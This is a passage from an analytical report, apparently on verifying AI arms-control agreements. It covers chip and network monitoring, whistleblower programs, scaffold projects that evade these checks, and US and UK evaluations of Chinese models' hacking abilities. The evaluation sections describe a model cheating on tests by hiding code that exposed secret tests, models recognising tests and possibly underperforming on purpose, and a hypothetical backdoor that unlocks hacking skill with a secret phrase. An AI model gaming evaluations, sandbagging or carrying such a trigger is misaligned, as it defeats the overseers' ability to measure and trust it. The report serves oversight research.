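The last column gives the judgment of Baker and colleagues, who designed the regime for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced AI chips working for several months. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. Their methods often depend on random samples and estimates, so a small violation is hard to tell from an error in the estimate. Even for a huge training run, they claim only that inspectors could check a rule covering, for example, 90% of the training data, not necessarily all of it. To check smaller projects, inspectors would also have to examine small computer clusters and perhaps consumer hardware.

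The project's 28 chips are about one seventieth of 2,000, so it falls well outside this scope. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap, since a powerful model may be dangerous even when it runs on a small scale. But they leave open whether two of the layers could cover projects this small.

### A declaration with nothing false in it

Under this regime, organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing declare their chips and what they ran on them, including models, data and training code. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips went undeclared.

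The company that rents the model to the engineers would truthfully declare that its chips performed inference for customers. Inspectors could check this by rerunning a random sample of the declared work on a trusted computer, and the same model would give the same answers. Most of the technical methods would find nothing, because they look for a difference between what an operator says its chips did and what they did.

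The declaration would not include the scaffold either. Baker and colleagues use "code" mainly to mean the algorithms for training a model. Their definition of "data" is broader and covers the prompts users send and the answers they get back. Inspectors could therefore see the scaffold only through the text it sends to the model.

### What the machines would record

The layer built into the chips could capture that text. It would work roughly like this:

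1. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software.
2. While the chip works, this software records which model produced which outputs from which inputs, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. The chip also keeps a count of the signed records, so that the operator can't quietly delete one.
4. Inspectors test the records inside a protected computing environment, which might reveal only whether the operator passed.

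These records would contain the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions, the commands the model wrote and the results it received. No other technical layer would reveal as much about a scaffold. An inspector might notice that one customer had sent the same 300 tasks 333 times with small changes to the instructions, a pattern that scaffold development produces. But a company improving its customer service agent produces the same pattern, and engineers could obscure it by varying the tasks or spreading the work over several accounts. Some parts of a scaffold, such as a linter or a rule for choosing among several attempts, run on an ordinary computer and may show up in the records only indirectly.

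The inspectors might never get this text. Many customers don't want their prompts stored, so Baker and colleagues suggest that those with small amounts of data could state that they comply instead. They argue that a large violation would then require an impractical number of customers to collude, but a scaffold project needs only one customer. The project's 400 gigabytes would be easy to store, since they would fill a fifth of a two-terabyte drive that costs about $90.

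The chips would also have to be secure against the state that owns them, and today's chips probably are not. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security technology. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid some of these problems because the inspectors' own devices do the recording. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors compare the sample with the declared work. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. All the text from the engineers' three months of work equals four seconds of that traffic. Most of the traffic would be intermediate numbers from the model's calculations, which look the same whoever sent the request. Working back from this data to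 the program that produced it is an unsolved problem, even for a training run. Taps closer to the chips would catch more, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary, very fast connections to fit them.

The third technical layer uses sensors to find out whether a data center did more computing than it declared. In one version, inspectors calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

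chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved)

If the chips were busy for much longer than that, they also did something else. Suppose the engineers' model runs in a data center with 10,000 chips. In three months these chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, of which the project uses about 60,000, or 0.28%. If the chips ran at 49% of full speed and the inspectors assumed 50%, 432,000 chip-hours would seem to be missing, about seven times what the project used. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day alone.

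Better sensors would reduce this error but wouldn't expose the project, because the company would declare the engineers' inference along with everyone else's, and the declared total would match the measured one.

### Ten people who could talk

Because the machines' records would show lawful inference, inspectors would depend on what people tell them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because governments have long experience with them and partly because staff can report on almost any kind of claim, including claims about how a developer works.

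Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower program could survive in a state that wants to silence its employees. The state would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had a long conversation with the inspectors. Employees could check what their employer has declared about their work, on a screen that neither side's representatives can see, and report anything that is wrong. The agreement could also offer them asylum or money. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023 under a program that pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

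Such a program depends on large numbers. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of people

| Project | People | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| The ten engineers | 10 | 10% |
| GPT-4, contributors named by OpenAI | 287 | 94% |
| Llama 3, contributors named by Meta | 529 | 99.5% |
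| Gemini, contributors named by Google DeepMind | 1,254 | Over 99.9% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and people in the same team influence one another. Each engineer would have to be nearly 7% likely to come forward for there to be an even chance of at least one report from them. The state can also choose ten people it trusts, which it can hardly do with a thousand.

The scaffold project does not need the builders, chip suppliers, maintenance crews and purchasing staff who might reveal a secret data center. Staff at the company that rents out the model see only another customer. The state also does not need specialists to deceive the inspectors' equipment, because the equipment would correctly record permitted inference.

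Whistleblowers can only report violations they recognize, and the engineers may not know that they are breaking an agreement. Their superiors could tell them that they are building a better programming assistant, and this might be true until someone else gave the finished agent another purpose. Johan Land also built his record-setting puzzle solver without a team, so if a project like his broke an agreement, there would be no colleague to report it.

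Interviews face similar difficulties. Inspectors would ask a limited set of agreed questions and look for contradictions between the answers. Colluding employees find it hard to avoid contradictions when they have to invent or conceal a training run. But the ten engineers could tell the truth about nearly everything, including that they write software, rent a model, and test the software on a set of tasks. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

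Inspectors would also have to know whom to interview. This is easier when a violation requires rare skills. To defeat the security features in chips, for example, a state would probably need experts in hardware security, and an academic interviewed for the study estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Inspectors could find most of these people and offer each a chance to talk. But scaffold work requires only programming skills and access to a model, and much of the software industry has both.

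National intelligence agencies do not need permission or a list of staff. An agency that broke into an engineer's laptop could copy the scaffold, its test results and the team's messages, which would be better evidence than anything the other five layers could produce. But the agency would first have to work out whose laptop to break into. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Those agencies can follow a nuclear program's sites, suppliers and shipments, but they would have little reason to look at an office of programmers. An agency might also hesitate to show other governments what it had stolen, and Baker and colleagues say a weakness of this layer is that third parties find the evidence hard to check.

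### Reading the code

If an informant does point to the office, inspectors could respond in the stages that Baker and colleagues propose for unclear findings. They could ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the suspected organization, then let more people examine its declarations. At a late stage they could read the code. In an emergency they could demand that the state turn off its declared AI chips, which would temporarily stop the engineers' tests and the work of every other customer.

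Reading the code would help more here than in most inspections, because the scaffold consists of code and text. But it would expose what the state most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information inspectors can take out of a secure room, ideally to a single yes or no, and they warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. A scaffold improvement can be much smaller than that, and an inspector could memorize a change like the two settings OpenAI turned on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

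AI agents could read the code in place of human inspectors. Unlike a fixed test, an agent could ask follow-up questions, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues consider this promising but don't know when such agents will be reliable enough. The state would have to trust that the agent leaks nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that the state hasn't tampered with it.

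Even inspectors who fully understood a scaffold's code would need a definition of a violation. They can compare a training run with a limit in FLOP, but no such number exists for a scaffold. They would have to run the scaffold to learn what it adds, since even a tool that looks useful can make an agent perform worse.

Harack and colleagues say researchers should learn to check, among other things, the code of algorithms and the exchanges between models and users for compliance. They assume for this purpose that the checking program can read the material in plain form inside a secure system. Such a check would cover the code a state submits but could not reveal a second version on another laptop.

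### Proving that no team exists

In an ordinary inspection, a state only has to show that something exists. Harack and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which a state can prove it has by detonating one. To prove that it lacks a capability, a state would have to rule out every place where the capability might be. A government could convince inspectors of what one team does, publish a law against scaffold work and even prosecute people under it, but this wouldn't show that it has no other team or that it isn't secretly ignoring the law.

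Inspectors can partly solve this problem. They mostly check what the state has declared, because a declaration contains a limited number of specific claims. They also compare declarations with other evidence to find omissions. Where an activity needs something scarce, such as chips, accounting for most of the supply limits what the state could be doing in secret.

This limit is useful for large training runs. But by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, about a million chips would remain untraced, enough for more than 35,000 scaffold projects of this size at once, so inspectors could not use the limit to tell whether one existed. Rules on algorithms would instead have to apply to the people who develop them, as Harack and colleagues argue.

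Counting programmers would be a poor substitute for counting chips. Baker and colleagues judge that leading AI researchers are only somewhat specialized in large-scale AI, since they do other work too and many people can learn the field. A scaffold team doesn't need leading researchers. Even if inspectors knew the name and employer of every programmer in a country, they could not tell which of them had spent the last three months rewriting an agent's instructions.

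Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based verification less suitable for supporting an agreement by itself, because it poses security risks and may be unreliable. They recommend using it alongside other methods, and note that governments could set it up comparatively quickly. Combining methods is reasonable for chips, since each can make up for failures in the others. At the scaffold project, the technical methods have no violation to detect, so verification would depend almost entirely on staff reports.

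The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. According to Harack and colleagues, one of the main reasons is that offensive and defensive research are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. A scaffold that finds faults in software poses a similar problem, because its owner can repair the faults or exploit them. States accepted the biological convention without verification partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They would not accept a chemical weapons convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

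Harack and colleagues are even more pessimistic about cyberweapons. They consider robust agreements about creating such weapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A scaffold for breaking into networks would be a weapon of this kind. Their optimistic forecast applies instead to rules on computing in data centers, which they think could become verifiable within a few years.

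### A lower limit, or a ban on the research

Negotiators could lower the threshold for monitoring, for example to the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. But a team with its own chips could run the same tests on 15 of them by taking about five and a half months instead of three, and the Darwin Gödel Machine search needed only about 13. A team that rented its chips would leave the same inference records as before. Limits on training would not help either, because the engineers do no training.

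A ban on research would at least apply to the activity itself, but negotiators would have to define which work it covers. A ban on everything that makes an AI system more capable would require a bank to get permission before rewriting its customer service agent's instructions, while a ban on only new training methods would leave scaffold work legal. An intermediate rule might forbid scaffolds that improve performance on certain dangerous tasks, but general improvements, such as a better way to keep track of earlier steps, can help with both dangerous and harmless tasks.

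Baker and colleagues suggest restricting compute-intensive experiments on algorithms to gain time if defenses against new AI abilities are not ready, though this would have significant drawbacks. Such experiments need many chips, so inspectors would have some chance of detecting them. The Darwin Gödel Machine search cost $22,000, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary academic research.

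Enforcing a broader ban would be intrusive because scaffold developers can work at home, so inspectors would need access to private computers, chat messages and the prompts that people send to models. Baker and colleagues already expect visits by all staff to be impractical for companies the size of the chipmaker TSMC, which has about 100,000 employees. Software developers are far more numerous and work for every kind of employer. A government that collected such records for a treaty could also use them against journalists or political opponents. Baker and colleagues worry about such power even in their own, much narrower regime, which is one reason they limit the regime to large-scale computing.

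A ban would also hurt researchers. Yang and colleagues, Land, and Zhang and colleagues all described their scaffolds openly, which is how outsiders know what scaffolds can do. Such work would need a license or would stop, and the public would lose its best evidence about the size of the effect. A state that intended to cheat would lose much less, because it does not publish its work.

States would also object because inspections can reveal more than the agreement requires, as Harack and colleagues describe. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. Harack and colleagues expect militaries to be similarly reluctant to reveal where their chips are or exactly what their key staff do. Enforcing a ban on scaffold work would require that kind of information about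 programmers in intelligence agencies, where a government is least likely to provide it.

### Replies from the regimes' defenders

Baker and colleagues could answer that they never promised to catch a project of this size. They suggest that focusing on large-scale computing may be an advantage because it limits government intrusion. They also don't expect verification to hold back any ability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They want it to monitor the most advanced systems so that governments can understand new abilities and use them for defense before they spread. A state that attacked with last year's model and a better scaffold would then face defenders who had had a year to prepare. This reply is good if defenses improve quickly enough, but weaker when a new scaffold gives an old model an ability that nobody saw in testing.

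Harack and colleagues argue more generally for controlling the early stages of AI production, because agreements on sources of power, such as coal and steel, tend to be sturdier than agreements on power itself, such as tanks. A scaffold is useless without a model, so limits on models also limit what scaffolds can achieve. Negotiators could account for scaffolds in advance by lowering the limit on training in proportion to the compute-equivalent gain they expect. But they would have to guess that gain, and a larger margin would rule out a greater number of useful models.

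The scaffold's dependence on AI could also work against the violator. Developers increasingly have AI write their scaffolds, as in the automatic searches described earlier. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an agreement could require developers to train such systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The AI could then report even a violator working alone. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research and substantial effort could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same with much more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

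If a state removed this training from a model, the people who did it could also become informants. That would help against a state that had to alter its own model, but less against a team whose requests look harmless one by one. "Shorten the old search results" is a sensible instruction for any agent, and a model that reported everyone who gave it would overwhelm inspectors with false alarms.

The strongest technical reply is to keep the model's weights on monitored machines. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and network taps might show that a powerful model stays inside such machines and that inspectors know of all its uses. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center, then monitoring the data center closely. The ten engineers could then still write any scaffold, but they could use it with that model only through a channel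 the inspectors could watch.

This would make the "possibly" entries in the table valuable, but it depends on chips and taps that are not yet secure enough and on governments agreeing to monitor all use of the model. It would not cover a model whose developer had already published the weights, or one that a state had already copied. For the models it did cover, inspectors would no longer need to find the team, but they would have to recognize a dangerous agent by its behavior among millions of permitted ones.

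## Testing systems in use: government evaluations of foreign models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can no longer confine the model to monitored machines, but they can download it, run it on rented chips and test it without the developer's help. American and British officials now do this with Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and again in 2026. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how Chinese models perform on hacking tasks. Both governments measured a rival's AI much as an arms-control verifier would have to, though neither was checking compliance with a treaty.

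### DeepSeek's models in American tests

In 2025 the center ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. In scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 got 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 73.5%, but the two were almost level on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, at 89.0% and 89.8%.

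In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the weights on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure a faulty setup had not lowered the scores. For multi-step tasks, it used the simple ReAct scaffold that comes with Inspect, AISI's testing software.

Each attempt at a bug in SWE-bench Verified had a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, a unit that counts some tokens more heavily than others:

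weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Suppose an agent calls the model 100 times and sends 50,000 tokens each time, mostly text it has sent before. That makes 5 million input tokens, of which perhaps 200,000 are unique. If the model writes 100,000 tokens, the attempt uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens. The budget allows two such attempts, whereas Johan Land's puzzle solver made up to 29.

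| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished puzzles) | Infer a rule from colored grids | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

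CAISI combines such scores with a method from school examinations. It assigns each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and every additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro received 800 points, Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 has an estimated 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

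CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the tests used. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included two that it considered uncontaminated, meaning that the answers had not appeared in a model's training data.

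CAISI gave every model the same scaffold, ReAct, and the same budget to make the scores comparable. This helps a government see which country is ahead, but a verifier who wants to know what V4 Pro could do for a hostile army would need to test it with the scaffold that suits it best, which may not be ReAct. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, scaffold and token budget.

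A government that welcomes a low score for its rival's model also has little reason to keep looking for a scaffold that would raise it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". Under an arms agreement the incentive might be the opposite, because a verifier that suspected a violation would want the highest score it could get.

### Chinese models in British hacking tests

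AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

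The other kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack by itself. On a range called The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

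AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. The two governments differed more on V4 Pro. CAISI found a lag of eight months and AISI found five on its short tasks, probably in part because CAISI's figure covers five fields and AISI's covers only one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware later in 2026, gives estimates from three to nine months.

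AISI says it did not try specific methods to bring out the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled partway through a range lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep a long plan going. A scaffold with better notes and planning might help with the second problem but would do little for the first.

When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American model as before. This is some evidence against a large hidden gain from a bigger budget alone, though it may have raised all the scores together.

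The two institutes then tested another Chinese model together, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and the hosting arrangements allowed only some tests. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it gained full control in none of 41 samples, compared with an average of 20 of 41 for the best American models.

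### The best of the scaffolds a tester tried

Evaluators call the effort to bring out the most a model can do elicitation. Its limits follow from what a capability score depends on:

- success rate = f(model, scaffold, inference budget)
- true capability = the highest success rate over all the scaffolds and budgets a user could have
- measured capability = the highest success rate over the scaffolds and budgets the tester tried

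A user could also choose any scaffold on the tester's list, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true one. Trying another scaffold can only raise the measured figure or leave it unchanged.

Even a trivial change to a scaffold can affect test scores. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI could use the prompt because Z.ai had published it on the model's download page, but a state that had found a much better scaffold for hacking would keep it private.

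The budget can matter more when a user can afford many attempts. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one run on its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro. If each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. Repeated attempts help only where failures don't alert the defenders or close the way in, and in a real network they often would.

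The inequality holds for true success rates, but a tester has only scores from a limited number of runs. If a tester tries many scaffolds and reports the best score, luck will account for part of that score, as it probably did for the best agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The test environment can also be too easy. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a way through. A model that completes it may still fail against a well-defended company.

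The scaffold experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how far the true figure might lie above the measured one. The table converts some of their results to CAISI's scale, on which a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds.

| Scaffold improvement | Success rate before and after | Odds multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' search, SWE-bench Verified | 67.1% → 75.4% | 1.5 | 71 |
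| Land's solver, ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% → 72.9% | 2.4 | 152 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% → 50.0% | 4.0 | 241 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% → 59.5% | 6.3 | 319 |

V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, and CAISI estimated that it lagged the American frontier by eight months. On that basis, the frontier gained about 58 points a month, and the gains from the scaffolds in the table would be equal to between one and five and a half months of progress. If the Chinese side had the most effective of these scaffolds and the American side had none, an eight-month lag could shrink to about three.

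The upper end of the range is probably too high for CAISI's tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from an unusually crude agent, and METR found that elaborate scaffolds do little better than ReAct on long technical tasks. Each gain in the table also comes from a single benchmark, while CAISI's points summarize results from many benchmarks.

Testers could narrow the gap by running automatic searches of their own. The searches described earlier cost roughly $1,400 to $22,000 on SWE-bench, so a government could afford one for every important foreign model whose weights it holds. The low cost that makes scaffold work hard to detect would then help the verifier too, though a secret team could search for longer or have better ideas.

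### No success in 30 runs

Suppose that a tester lets an agent attempt a dangerous task 30 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest p that the tester cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or 9.5%

For larger numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, here 10%. The table shows how the limit falls as the number of runs increases, and what those runs would cost at AISI's estimate of $46 for one GLM-5.2 run on a cyber range.

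| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $230 |
| 10 | 26% | $460 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $1,380 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $4,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $13,800 |

An attacker with a 9.5% success rate per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

A short test can easily miss an ability, as the Kimi K3 results show. One success in ten runs is compatible with any true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, all ten runs fail 35% of the time, and the two institutes would then have reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the attack.

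Kimi K3's 41 failures on ExploitBench are harder to interpret because each involved a different flaw. If the attempts were independent, they imply an average success rate across those flaws of at most about 7%. But one failed attempt on a particular flaw leaves a success rate of up to 95% possible for that flaw, and an attacker may need only one flaw that works.

Each of these limits applies to one model with one scaffold and one budget, so a tester who changes the scaffold has to start counting again from zero. Getting the limit below 9.5% for each of ten scaffolds takes 300 runs, and those runs don't set a limit for an eleventh.

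### Safety margins and repeat tests

Because the measured figure is a lower bound, an agreement would need to raise the alarm some way below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose that negotiators want to act before any system can complete a certain attack half the time, and that they allow for a hidden scaffold that multiplies the odds by ten. That is more than any gain in the table of scaffold improvements. The alarm level is then:

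- odds at a 50% success rate = 1
- 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1
- success rate at odds of 0.1 = 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 9.1%

Thirty runs without a success would not be quite enough to clear a system, since they leave 9.5% possible. Thirty-two runs would leave 8.9%.

With a margin this wide, Kimi K3 would set off the alarm on The Last Ones with its one success in ten, although it was far behind the best American models. A margin in odds also doesn't protect against a scaffold that makes an impossible task possible, as the Duke harness did for Claude Opus 4.6 in one ARC-AGI-3 game, because multiplying odds of zero by ten still gives zero.

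A new release of the weights is an obvious reason to test again. The same weights also need new tests when someone publishes a much better scaffold, because it can improve old models too, and when inference becomes cheap enough for users to make many more attempts. AISI points out that a published model never disappears, since people keep copies that the developer can't withdraw. A score for GLM-5.2 from July 2026 shows what testers could do with it that month, but someone may still be running the same files in 2028.

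Testing on a fixed schedule would catch unannounced improvements, though perhaps only after the testers' own scaffolds had caught up with them. Yearly tests look too infrequent, because AISI estimates the gap between the best closed and open models at 4 to 7 months. Computing is cheap enough for monthly tests, since ten range runs with GLM-5.2 cost about $460. Expert time would probably cost more, because somebody has to look for better scaffolds and read the logs.

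### Three time horizons for one model

Measurement can also fail even when the developer cooperates with the tester. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold (METR 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

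| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. If a treaty set a limit of 100 hours, whether the model complied would depend on which scoring rule was used.

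Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the assigned work. A verifier worried about hacking might count some cheating as success, because breaking into the test's own files is a form of hacking. The scaffold also matters, since METR believes its prompt wording can influence how often a model cheats.

METR judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That evidence included benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, which a foreign government would probably not receive.

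A model might also do worse on a test on purpose. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its testing environment, which shows some ability to recognize a test. METR does not report that the model held back, and the model's cheating tended to raise its score. The concern is more that a model with this ability could deliberately underperform, or that a developer could train it to.

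Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by models and by developers, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A state could, for example, train a published model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Its own agents would use the phrase, while foreign testers would see a harmless model, much as regulators saw low emissions when they tested Volkswagens in the laboratory. Scher and Thiergart think effective evaluations may require fine-tuning the model or examining its internals, which open weights make possible. CAISI tested the models only with their built-in safeguards in place. Evaluators probably cannot prove that they have brought out a model's full ability, and Scher and Thiergart suspect that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

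There is little sign so far that Chinese developers hide abilities in this way. They compete for customers, so they have reason to show high scores, and DeepSeek published higher figures than CAISI measured. An agreement that punished high scores would change that incentive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) already warns that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

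### Showing that the tested system is the deployed one

A test is useful only if people use the system that was tested. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's paid service might give different results.

If a model is available online, evaluators can repeat their tests on the public service and compare the scores. This may reveal a large change. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of behavior can't verify that the model in service is the expected one. The service's own labels can't verify this either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found cases where a service returned the same "system fingerprint", an identifier attached to its answers, for models with different names.

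Secure enclaves could provide better evidence. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. A test that protects both sides might run as follows, combining the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025) with the general method of remote attestation:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that will run. The evaluator notes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
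2. The enclave starts, and the processor signs a report that contains the hash of the code and configuration inside it. The report also contains a random number from the evaluator, so the developer can't reuse an old one.
3. The evaluator checks the signature against the chipmaker's key. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.
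5. When the developer later offers the model to users, it runs it in another enclave. If the hashes of weights and code match, users are getting the model that the evaluator tested.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that proof of this kind was one to four years away, and they were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a determined state. *Trusting What You Cannot See* still describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical because of memory limits and lost speed. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, no system yet exists for managing the necessary keys at commercial scale.

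Even a perfect enclave would miss most scaffolds, because a scaffold usually runs elsewhere, on a customer's laptop or a rented server, and sends text to the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the enclave's signed report covers a hash of the code and configuration the operator loaded at the start. If OpenAI had served GPT-5.2 from an enclave, the report would have looked the same for a student's single question as for Land's puzzle solver.

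An agreement could require the developer to put the scaffold into the enclave too. Every edit would then change the hash and require a new test, which would be impractical for scaffolds that change daily or rewrite themselves. A customer could also still write an outer program that gives the approved agent many small tasks and combines the answers. The enclave could limit how many tokens each customer uses, but a customer could get around the limit by opening several accounts.

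### Systems that outsiders cannot run

The American and British evaluators needed no help to test the foreign models because the developers had published the weights or offered the models online. For closed American models, they had cooperation that no rival would give. The capability tests ran with the developers' misuse filters switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. A foreign government that bought a subscription to the same models would have tested them with the filters on.

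Outsiders cannot download or buy access to a model that a company uses only for its own research, or that an army uses only on its own network. They cannot test it unless a law or treaty forces the owner to admit evaluators. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs, for instance in a country's economy or armed forces, that it is using far more capable AI than it has shown. They expect two important uses, cyber operations and AI development, to be hard to detect this way. They also mention that a state could steal a rival's model and evaluate it, which would at least show what the weights can do with the thief's own scaffolds.

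A state can also combine public weights with a private scaffold. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is already hard to track. Use inside a foreign army would be even harder to track. If an army runs GLM-5.2 in its own scaffold, evaluators in other countries who test the same weights will learn only what the model can do in the scaffold they use.

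## Tracing scaffolds through records of use: the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

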